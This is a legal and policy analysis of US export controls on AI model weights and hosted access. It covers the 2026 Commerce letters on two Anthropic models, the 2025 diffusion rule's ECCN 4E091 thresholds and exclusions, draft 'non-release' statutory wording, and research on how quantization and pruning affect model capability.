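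Export law defines technology by what it is for. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the statute covers information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some item, which can be a physical product, a program or another technology. The EAR uses "required" instead of "necessary". Either way, someone has to name the item that the information helps to make or use, and Lutnick's letter did not name one. Officials feared cyberattacks, so Commerce could have named software for carrying them out. It would then have had to explain why a general-purpose model is "required" for such software when programmers have long written it without one.

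The word "model" is also ambiguous. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The January 2025 diffusion rule listed only weights. If "model" means the weights, the claim is strong, since Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". But ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would apply only to the foreign employees who work with the files. If "model" means the running service, the control would apply to every user, but it is much harder to say what information users receive.

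The claim that a reply reveals the technology is weak because the user receives only the answer, not M's weights, source code or architecture. A 500-word answer from M takes up about three kilobytes. About 270 million such answers would take up as much space as M's weights but still wouldn't contain any of the weights. If the customer is in Toronto, only the answer leaves the United States, though Commerce might say that the reply is itself a transmission out of the country.

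Rozenshtein suggests avoiding this problem by treating the model's answer as the technology. If a model writes working code for breaking into a power company's network, that code may be information necessary for a controlled item, and the user has received it. The theory is plausible for answers of that kind but does not extend to a translated email, so it supports a licence requirement for certain outputs, not for the whole service. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models but no category of output.

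Commerce's best argument is distillation, through which a user could gain something lasting from a service that never hands over a file. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models by questioning them systematically. But distillation requires a massive number of questions, and a Canadian programmer who asks Fable 5 to correct one function gets nothing that anyone could use to build a rival. At most, the argument shows that a completed campaign of bulk querying resembles a release. If it were extended further, nearly every online service would count as a release of the software behind it, since a competitor can imitate most programs after studying enough of their behaviour.

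### Objections from export law, and possible replies

Harvard Law Review applies the 2016 BIS rule to distillation and concludes that a user who could in theory extract a model's abilities has only potential access to them, which is not a release. Commerce could reply that the risk is no longer theoretical because some laboratories have already extracted abilities this way. That is a fair answer about those laboratories, but all other users would still have only potential access.

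The treatment of object code supports the same conclusion. The deemed-export rule excludes it, even though an engineer can slowly reconstruct something like the human-readable source from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if laborious extraction doesn't turn object code into a release, the chance of distillation shouldn't turn model access into one. API users have an even stronger case than this comparison suggests because, unlike someone with the object code, they don't hold a complete working program. However, the comparison only helps foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad can still be an export, so Legion's developers in Canada could not have relied on the exclusion alone.

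The more useful precedents for them are three advisory opinions that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. As Mayer Brown summarizes the agency's position, remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026. Commerce could argue that they concerned ordinary software and that an AI model that can find unknown security flaws is a different kind of product. But the opinions, at least as Mayer Brown describes them, considered whether the provider had transferred anything controlled, not how dangerous the software was.

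Members of Congress seem to have shared the agency's older view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items under the EAR. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take it as a sign that BIS lacked this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and Commerce could say that this one would only confirm a power BIS already had.

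The exception for published technology, which Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out" for Anthropic, raises a further difficulty. Any member of the public could use Fable 5 from June 9 until June 12. If its replies revealed the technology, Anthropic had arguably published it, and published technology falls outside the EAR. If its replies revealed nothing, there was no release. Commerce could respond by pointing to any terms of service that limit what customers may do with the outputs, because technology counts as published only when people may pass it on freely. It could also argue that the exception does not cover Mythos 5, which was never offered to the general public.

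Commerce could draw an analogy to the Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which already cover some "cloud-based services". But the Treasury relies on a different statute, which covers transactions and dealings in property as well as exports. The analogy may also work against Commerce, because it suggests that a regulator can control a service by naming it outright, without broadening the meaning of a word that describes the transfer of technology.

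Commerce said little in public about any of this. According to Dawn, it did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority, and when Lutnick eased the controls, a spokesman praised the speed of the department's work. On June 18, four House members, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained in unrestricted use.

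The department could make a more modest defence. Mayer Brown describes a narrow reading in which BIS was responding to what these two models could produce, not claiming power over AI models in general. The firm suggests that BIS could strengthen that reading by publishing technical thresholds in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models were affected. A law against releasing weights would still have to specify whether a user receives anything when the model answers, because the thresholds would not settle that.

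### Services that give more than text

In the simplest case, a user types a question and reads the answer. Developers also sell services that give customers more access to the model, and their own staff have even more.

Some APIs return token probabilities, the figures a model calculates for the words it might produce next, which customers use to judge the model's confidence in an answer. These probabilities reveal more about how the model works than its text does. Researchers have also shown that outsiders can sometimes recover limited information about a hosted model through its API. Counting every such disclosure as a release would be too strict, since developers routinely publish facts about a model's size and design. But if the law exempted everything an API returns, a developer could build an API that sent out the weights themselves, a few thousand at a time. The definition should depend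 on whether the recipient gets enough to rebuild a substantial part of the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning is not a release if the tuned weights stay with the developer. Suppose a hospital uploads medical records and M's developer trains a special version of M on them. The contract may call the result "the hospital's model", but the new weights are on the developer's servers and the hospital uses them through the API. The hospital has received no copy, and the developer can still withdraw the service. If the hospital can download the tuned weights, doing so is a transfer. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the weights stay on the developer's servers. That is a reason to supervise the service, but calling it a release would not improve the supervision.

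Many people use a hosted model without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that a sales tool or coding program might send requests to Fable 5 automatically, so a foreign employee who had never opened an Anthropic account could still trigger the licence requirement. Under a mandate with the same reading of "release", a business that built a product on M's API would be releasing M to its own customers. The business could hardly comply, since it has never had any weights to secure.

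Staff who handle the weights directly differ from all these users. At M's developer, an engineer maintains the storage system and can open or copy the 800 GB of weights, while a colleague in sales uses M only through an internal chat page. If both are foreign nationals without permanent residency, export law probably treats the engineer's access as a release, and on the older reading it does not count the salesperson's use as one. Lutnick's first letter, as Anthropic understood it, barred both kinds of employee.

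Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a ban on foreign nationals would lock most of the American laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. They say up to 70% of the technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That figure overstates the effect, because the deemed-export rule does not apply to the many foreign-born engineers who are citizens or permanent residents. Excluding the others is still a practical problem because, as Rozenshtein points out, they might include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

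A non-release mandate can base the test for employees on whether their job requires access to the weights and whether the developer has authorized that access, without considering their nationality. Giving an engineer authorized access for her work would then not count as a release, but she would be releasing the weights if she copied them to a friend's computer.

### Wording that leaves hosted use outside "release"

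A definition could keep the hosted service lawful by stating what a recipient must obtain before a release has occurred:

> A person releases the weights of a covered model by giving an unauthorized person a copy of them, the means to make a copy, or enough information to reconstruct a substantial part of them. Letting others send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, or training a version of the model for their use, is not a release as long as the weights stay on equipment that the developer or an authorized custodian controls. This exemption does not cover outputs that contain the weights or are enough to reconstruct a substantial part of them.

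The phrase "the means to make a copy" departs from the BIS view of potential access. For most technology, it may be sensible to count a release only once somebody has actually looked at it. Weights are different because a person with the password to the storage system can copy all of M in minutes. Ordinary API users have no such means, so the phrase doesn't affect them.

The word "reconstruct" keeps distillation out of the definition, because distilling M does not recover any of its weights. If a customer distills M without the developer's knowledge, the developer should not be guilty of releasing weights. A legislator who wants to stop distillation can prohibit it separately and apply the prohibition to whoever does it. The phrase "a substantial part" is vaguer, but a regulator could help by publishing limits on what an API may return and protecting hosts that stay within them from liability.

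The exemption is confined to equipment that the developer or a custodian controls, which excludes the phone app with encrypted weights inside.

This wording would not stop a government from restricting a hosted model on other grounds. Before the June letters, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that an independent assessment finds unacceptably dangerous. A statute could grant that power with its own criteria and a right of appeal. A definition in a new mandate also would not bind Commerce when it applies the EAR, unless Congress amended the export statute too. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did so in the letter that ended the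 June controls.

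## The 2025 United States rule on controlled model weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a general rule that covered model weights but not hosted access, unlike the June 2026 letters, which restricted access to two named models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to the export-control list. BIS wrote that it was imposing "no new restrictions" on apps and APIs, so that customers abroad could still use the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

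BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026. The text is still useful to anyone drafting a non-release mandate, because BIS had to decide which numbers count as weights, how to measure a model's training, and what to do when a stronger model is already public.

Like most American regulations, the rule has a preamble, in which BIS explained its aims, and a regulatory text, which sets out the changes to the EAR. Only the regulatory text binds exporters, though a court may consult the preamble where the text is unclear. The two parts differ on several points, which may be why summaries of the rule disagree.

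### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The heading of the entry reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Notes underneath define both words.

"Parameters" means "any value learned during training", such as weights and biases (constants that the model adds to its intermediate results). The definition sets no minimum number of values or required file format. It excludes the architecture, training code and data. BIS explained that architectures and code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, whereas producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. M's developer could therefore have emailed the small file describing M's architecture to a colleague in Brazil without exporting anything under this entry.

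The letter E in the entry's number marks it as technology rather than software, which has the letter D. BIS had called AI models "software programs" in the preamble, but it listed the weights as technology, which brought them within the deemed-export rule. That rule excludes object code, and a developer would have found it hard to argue that the listed weights were object code.

"Operations" are the mathematical steps of pre-training and any later training, including fine-tuning. Collecting and curating the data doesn't count. BIS worked out the arithmetic for a network with a single layer, in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, it has N = 500,000 weights. To process one training example, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2N operations. Working back from the error to find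 how each weight should change takes another 4N. Each example therefore takes 6N, or three million operations, and a data set of D examples takes 6ND. This six-operations rule gives 2 × 10^26 operations for M's 400 billion weights and 83 trillion tokens.

The count covers a model's whole training history, so a model can enter the list partway through training. A checkpoint (a copy of the unfinished weights) saved 40% of the way through M's training would have taken 8 × 10^25 operations and would not have been on the list, but one saved at the halfway point would have been. Fine-tuning by a customer could also put a model on the list. If a developer stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and a customer fine-tuned the model with another 2 × 10^24, the customer's version would reach 1.01 × 10^26.

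### Counting training on another model's outputs

A threshold based on a simple count of operations would have been easy to avoid. A developer could train a large model, use it to generate training data for a small one, and export only the small one. BIS addressed this in a technical note on generated data.

The note applied if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data that came from a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train that other model. Different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model counted as one model. If several models with unpublished weights had supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest, and no training operation counted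 twice.

A student model with 8 billion weights might be trained on a trillion tokens, half of them written by M. Training the student takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/2,000 of the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so M used about 4 × 10^23 operations to write its half of the data. The student's official total includes both amounts plus the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train M. That total is slightly higher than M's, although the student's weights fit in a 16 GB file and include none of M's weights. ECCN 4E091 thus covered some distilled models that a definition based only on copying would miss.

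The count jumps at the 10% threshold. If M had generated 9% of the student's data, the total would have stayed at 4.8 × 10^22 operations, but at 11% it would have passed 2 × 10^26, more than 4,000 times as much. M's developer could also have avoided the note by first putting M's answers on a public website, since published data didn't trigger it. An outsider who had distilled M through its API probably wouldn't have known how many operations to count for M, because closed developers rarely disclose that number.

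The note may also have applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and then trains on its own attempts. These attempts are unpublished data from a single model, so on a natural reading the developer had to count the operations used to produce them if they were used in more than a tenth of the training. The developer would not have had to count the model's earlier training a second time.

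### The three exclusions

Under its simplest exclusion, ECCN 4E091 did not control the parameters of any model, however large, that had been "published" as section 734.7 defines the word. But if M's developer had posted M under a licence that prohibited redistribution, M might not have counted as published, and every download abroad would then have been an unlicensed export.

BIS also excluded closed models that were behind the strongest published one. It reasoned that nobody would bother to divert the weights of a weaker closed model when a stronger one was free to download. In the preamble BIS described this as a comparison of how powerful the models are. The regulatory text compares training operations instead, in three steps:

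1. Find the most capable published model, "according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to match it with the most efficient published training methods.
3. Exclude any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

BIS added that the number in the second step should not fall as algorithms improve. Without that statement, a new training method that was twice as efficient could have put models back on the list after their developers had lawfully sent them abroad. An exporter could classify its own model if it relied on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise it could ask BIS for a classification.

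Comparing operations gives odd results when a developer has secret methods. Suppose a developer using published methods needs 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model, and M's developer has a private technique that doubles the value of each operation. M took 2 × 10^26 operations but performs like a model that took 4 × 10^26 with published methods. The exclusion would have applied to M even though M is stronger than the best open model. BIS wrote in the preamble that proprietary advances let closed developers get more from the same computing power. An inefficiently trained closed model that took 3.5 × 10^26 operations would have stayed on the list even if it was weaker than the open one.

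Using an aggregate score is also debatable. A closed model might be unremarkable at mathematics and translation but unusually good at designing viruses, which was one of the dangers BIS had in mind. Its average score, and the operations behind it, would be poor measures of that danger.

The last exclusion is for models built on published weights. BIS wanted people to be able to fine-tune open models without a licence for the result, even if they kept it private. The regulatory text allows additional training of up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. Some summaries wrongly give the percentage as 10%, which is the figure in the note on generated data.

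The difference between the two parts of the rule can determine whether a model is controlled. Suppose the strongest published model took 8 × 10^25 operations, which is also the number needed to match it, and a company adds 2.3 × 10^25. The total is 1.03 × 10^26, just over the threshold. A quarter of 8 × 10^25 is 2 × 10^25, so the company has exceeded the limit in the preamble but not the one in the regulatory text. The regulatory text governs, so the model is not controlled.

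It is less clear what the 25% is a share of. The entry has two notes numbered 2. One describes the operations needed to match the strongest published model, and the other, a technical note, defines operations in general. The first fits better because only it yields a particular number. But in a separate condition for approved data centres, BIS measured a 25% limit on fine-tuning against the original model's own training. The lower limit could apply if a company starts from a published model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching the strongest one takes 3 × 10^26. The company may add 7.5 × 10^25 operations if the 25% is a share of those needed to match the strongest model, but only 3 × 10^25 if it is a share of those used to train the original model.

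### Classifying M twice

In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This example assumes that a developer would then have needed 5 × 10^25 operations to match the best open-weight model. M was trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its weights are unpublished. None of the exclusions applies, so M is on the list.

A year later another company publishes Q, a hypothetical open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. M's weights are still closed and unchanged, but they now fall outside ECCN 4E091, so its developer no longer needs a licence under that entry to send them to a customer in Brazil. A successor to M that took 5 × 10^26 operations to train remains covered by the entry until someone publishes a better model than Q. The table gives the result at each stage, using the first reading of the 25% limit.

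| Operations needed to match the strongest published model | Control on closed models starts at | M (2 × 10^26) | M's successor (5 × 10^26) | Extra training allowed on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 (after Q) | 3 × 10^26 | Not controlled | Controlled | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Not controlled | Not controlled | 1.5 × 10^26 |

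Q's developer could be in any country, because the definition of "published" doesn't depend on nationality. A Chinese company could therefore have narrowed an American export control by releasing a strong model. Under this test, publishing Kimi K3's weights would have exempted every American closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match Kimi K3.

That result is defensible for an export control. If China's armed forces can download Q, keeping M from them achieves little, and the licence requirement only costs American companies sales. The control would have applied only to closed models more capable than the best open ones. If open models had caught up completely, it would have covered almost nothing.

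### Licences and foreign-made weights

An exporter needed a licence to send listed weights to any country, with an exception for companies from allied countries that stored them securely. The requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. It did not cover transfers inside the United States, except deemed exports to foreign persons. For example, M's developer could have given copies to 500 American-owned companies in Texas without a licence from BIS.

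Permanent regular employees were exempt from the deemed-export requirement if their employer was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed allies. A Canadian or Indian engineer on the permanent staff of M's developer could have worked with the weights in California without a licence. As the company understood it, Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic contained no such exemption.

The rule contains three versions of how BIS would decide on applications. In the preamble, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights. On the next page, it wrote that it would presume approval for the listed destinations and denial for all others. Under the regulatory text, in section 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presume denial for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed countries, and would have no presumption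 for anyone else.

The wording matters for companies that work across borders. If a Brazilian company wanted M's weights for its Berlin office, the preamble's test by destination would have favoured approval because Germany is on the list, but the regulatory text led to a presumption of denial because the company's headquarters were in Brazil. For a German company with an office in São Paulo, the results would have been reversed.

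BIS gave two reasons for being so strict. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could permanently have the model's full capabilities, and basic computer equipment is enough to copy and send the files. BIS wrote that after one diversion, it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading around the world.

The United States also claimed authority over some weights that foreigners had trained abroad. It used a foreign-direct-product rule, which extends American export controls to things made abroad with American technology or equipment. Section 734.9(l) treats a data centre as a "plant" and its chips and servers as "major components". If those components were under certain EAR controls, any listed weights produced in the plant were controlled too. A Paris company that trained a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on such chips in Sweden would have needed American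 permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer. BIS justified the claim by pointing out that training on this scale requires advanced chips, and that many foreign developers use ones made with American technology.

A note to that section extends it to foreign weights that someone has trained further or altered after the original training, and gives fine-tuning and quantization as examples. BIS explained in the preamble that further training on uncontrolled hardware would not exempt the weights from the controls, so the Paris company could not have avoided them by doing the last stage of training on other chips.

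ECCN 4E091 doesn't mention quantization. M's developer might have argued that BIS knew how to name compressed copies and had left them out of the main entry. BIS could have answered that rounding M's weights does not change how many operations M took to train. A drafter can avoid this dispute by putting a note on compressed copies in the main definition, where it covers both domestic and foreign weights.

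### What the rule meant for a developer who published

The diffusion rule allowed M's developer to publish M. BIS wrote that it would not require a licence to export the weights of open-weight models, in keeping with its general practice. It also added an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" to a list of security conditions for approved data centres. The developer could have published M worldwide, including in Brazil, without applying for a licence, even though an application to send M to a single Brazilian company would have faced a presumption of denial.

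The developer could still have run into trouble by uploading M to a server in Singapore the night before the launch, because an unpublished copy would have left the United States before the exclusion for published weights applied. A cautious developer would have published from an American server.

The word "intentional" appeared only in the exemption for data centres. ECCN 4E091 relied on the general definition of "published", so a leak might have removed M from the list too.

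BIS gave several reasons for exempting open models from the controls. It had found none above the threshold, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones because their developers had used less computing power and lacked some private techniques. It also said that publishing models lets small research groups study their safety or build defences against cyberattacks, and lets governments assess their risks. Small companies had used open models to build many of the leading translation applications. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, and it promised to keep monitoring them.

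A critic can reply that the exclusion was much broader than the reasons for it. BIS was describing the open models of January 2025, none of which was known to have crossed the threshold, but it excluded all published models, including future ones of any size. If someone had published a model ten times the size of M, BIS could have responded only after the weights were out. Yet BIS itself had justified presuming denial on the grounds that a single diversion may be impossible to reverse. The assumption that open models lag behind also looked weaker by July 2026, when Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models.

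BIS's best defence was that the companies with the most advanced models did not want to publish them. It wrote that these companies held their weights closely in practice, and it could have amended the rule if that changed. This made commercial secrecy the main safeguard against release, but a company losing customers to its rivals may decide it gains more by publishing.

Supporters of open models also had reason to object. BIS based the exclusion on its current view of the risks, so a business that built products on open weights could not be sure that later versions would remain free of controls.

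Most of the criticism on record was about other parts of the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule since it was announced. Under the Trump administration, BIS itself called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation", in a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS also complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries "to second-tier status", according to the research company Kharon. The complaint about complexity applies to the weight controls too, given the conflicting figures and presumptions, but none of these objections is about whether publication should be unrestricted.

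For a non-release mandate, the lesson is that ECCN 4E091 can supply a definition of weights and a way of measuring training, but the mandate needs the opposite treatment of publication. Suppose Congress copied the entry and replaced the licence requirement with the words "no person shall release". M's developer posts M on a public website. M is now "published", and the entry no longer covers it. The developer could argue that it had released nothing to which the law applied. A court might well reject the argument, but one sentence would prevent it:

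> Whether a model is covered is decided as of the moment before the release.

The exclusion for closed models behind the best open one would also work differently in a mandate. It would let American developers publish any model that took fewer operations than are needed to match a foreign release such as Q. That may be sensible, since banning the publication of models weaker than Q would protect nobody. But developers with secret methods could raise the limit by themselves. In the earlier example, M took 2 × 10^26 operations and performs like a model that took 4 × 10^26. If the limit is 3 × 10^26, M's developer may publish M. M then becomes the strongest published model, and the limit rises to 4 × 10^26, although nobody has published a covered model. A mandate could prevent this by comparing capabilities directly, or by having a regulator set the limit on fixed dates.

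### Non-enforcement and repeal

The diffusion rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and that it had told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

The announcement did not repeal the diffusion rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined it in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). According to one version of the press release, the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission; according to another, it had "initiated" one. Commerce told the auditors that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. It also found that the blanket policy of non-enforcement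 was a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before the policy could take effect.

ECCN 4E091 was still law in June 2026, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but his letters relied on other powers. The entry would not have helped him much, because it covered weights and he wanted to stop foreigners from using the models.

Companies that exported listed weights during these months took a small legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the export statute has a five-year limitation period, so a later administration might have tried to punish exports that this one ignored. The exporter could have answered that it had relied on the department's announcement. Pillsbury also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item one knows was exported unlawfully. That could have extended the risk to people who later received or used the exported copy.

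The formal repeal took 18 months. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and had withdrawn it by mid-March. The government's regulatory agenda had described the rule as rescinding "portions" of the framework, which did not make clear whether the weight controls would be repealed. Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that BIS then planned to finish by September 30, the end of the fiscal year, but BIS missed that date.

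BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule through a new interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which it released in mid-November 2026. The new rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on November 19 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), with the citation 91 FR 74970 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). In it, BIS wrote that the old rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The repeal removed both ECCN 4E091 and the foreign-direct-product rule for weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

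The replacement controls computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate The Vanguard USA repeated from TechCrunch. The control may stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips to train a large model, but it doesn't restrict what an American developer does with weights it already has.

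The new rule departs from BIS's older opinions on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, and takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers. This adds to the doubt that Lutnick had authority over access to Anthropic's models, since he acted without such a law.

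M's developer therefore no longer needs a licence under ECCN 4E091 to send M abroad. Sanctions and the general rules on military users still apply, and Commerce could write to the developer as it wrote to Anthropic. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

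## Quantized and pruned copies, and how to show that a file is a copy

The main entry of the diffusion rule left out compressed weights, but a non-release mandate would need to cover them. Few people could run M from the developer's original 800 GB, so anyone who obtained the files would probably shrink them first, by quantization or pruning. Both methods change the file but may preserve most of the model's abilities.

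### What quantization and pruning do to the file

To quantize a model, software chooses a scale for each small group of weights. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds to a whole number, and stores the whole numbers along with the scale. Four bits allow only 16 whole numbers, such as −8 to 7. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.04. The largest is 0.70, and dividing it by 7 gives a scale of 0.1.

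| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Whole number stored | Value when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

When the model runs, the computer multiplies each whole number by the scale. Three of the four weights have changed, and the smallest has become zero. Nobody can recover the originals from the compressed file alone, because every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1.

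M's 4-bit copy takes up 200 GB, plus about 6 GB for the scales if the software uses groups of 128 weights, a common size. Almost every number differs from the developer's, since a weight keeps its exact value only if it is a multiple of its scale. Some popular formats keep the more sensitive weights at higher precision. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Benazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one of these formats to shrink the open model Qwen3-30B from 61.1 to 18.6 GB, or almost five bits per weight. At that rate M would take up about 244 GB.

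The simplest way to quantize a model is to round each weight to the nearest step. Other methods, such as GPTQ, use sample text to choose the rounding so that each layer's output stays close to the original. Two people who quantize M to 4 bits can therefore end up with quite different files.

Pruning can remove single weights or whole parts of a model. Software prunes single weights by setting the least important ones to zero. The weight matrices keep their dimensions, so the file shrinks only if its format skips the zeros. Removing whole layers shrinks the file directly. So does removing experts from a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel blocks ("experts") in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B shrank from 61.1 GB to 46.6 GB with a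 quarter of its experts removed, and to 32.1 GB with half removed.

A quantized copy still has a number for every original weight, but almost all the numbers have changed. A pruned copy has fewer numbers, and those that remain can be identical to the developer's.

### How much ability survives

Quantizing a large model to 4 bits with a good method usually lowers its scores very little. Benazir and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B on seven kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. Its average score was 0.8143 at 16 bits and 0.8127 at 4 bits. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights completed 81.3% of its tasks at 16 bits and 80.0% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fitted into about 6.5 GB.

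The rounding method can matter as much as the number of bits. Lian, Krichene and colleagues compared several methods on models that reason at length before they answer (*Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, 2026). The table gives some of their scores in per cent. AWQ and HQQ are two further rounding methods.

| Model | Version | Competition mathematics (AIME25) | Average of six reasoning tests | Average of three general tests |
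|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16 bits | 86.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4 bits, GPTQ | 86.7 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 bits, GPTQ | 83.3 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 bits, HQQ | 63.3 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 76.7 | 72.5 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 bits, GPTQ | 73.3 | 71.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 bits, round to nearest | 50.0 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 bits, AWQ | 20.0 | 45.7 | 60.3 |

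AIME25 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and the other tests used 100 questions each, so differences of a point or two mean little. The large drops are real and occur mostly in long reasoning, where a small early error can spoil the answer. Compressed models may also take longer to reach an answer. The 3-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as much reasoning as the original.

Many models fail at 2 bits, but further training can repair much of the damage. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that a 2-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-4B scored 4.80% on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, while a 2-bit version trained to work at that precision scored 78.27%. *Right On Q* (2026) describes a different kind of recovery training that brought 3-bit versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B within four points of their average scores at full precision.

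Larger models seem to tolerate rounding better. According to *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), 2-bit copies of Qwen3-8B often repeated themselves or ran out of tokens before answering, while those of Qwen3-32B had only mild versions of these problems. Qwen3-235B was the model closest in size to M that Benazir and colleagues tested. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 4.31 to 4.41 at 4 bits. A 4-bit copy of M would probably be nearly as capable as M, though individual abilities can decline more than the average. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found typical losses of 1–4% in smaller, older models, but one of them dropped 14% on a toxicity test.

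Pruning is less predictable. In *The Structural Scalpel* (2025), LLaMA3-70B kept about 95% of its average performance after whole-layer pruning removed 20% of the model, and about 91% after it removed 30%. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B averaged 0.643 over eight tests when it kept half of its experts, 0.546 when it kept 40%, and 0.429 when it kept a quarter. Those tests include yes-or-no and four-option questions, so guessing alone would earn a good part of the lowest score.

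Researchers disagree about how harmful expert pruning is. *REAP the Experts* (2025), which introduced a widely used method, calls it "near-lossless" for large models even when half of the experts are removed. Benazir and colleagues used the same method, removed fewer experts, and still found that pruning caused most of the damage in their experiments. The perplexity of Qwen3-235B rose from 4.31 to 6.50. The disagreement may come partly from how damage is measured, because a pruned model can get worse at predicting encyclopedia text and still solve programming problems.

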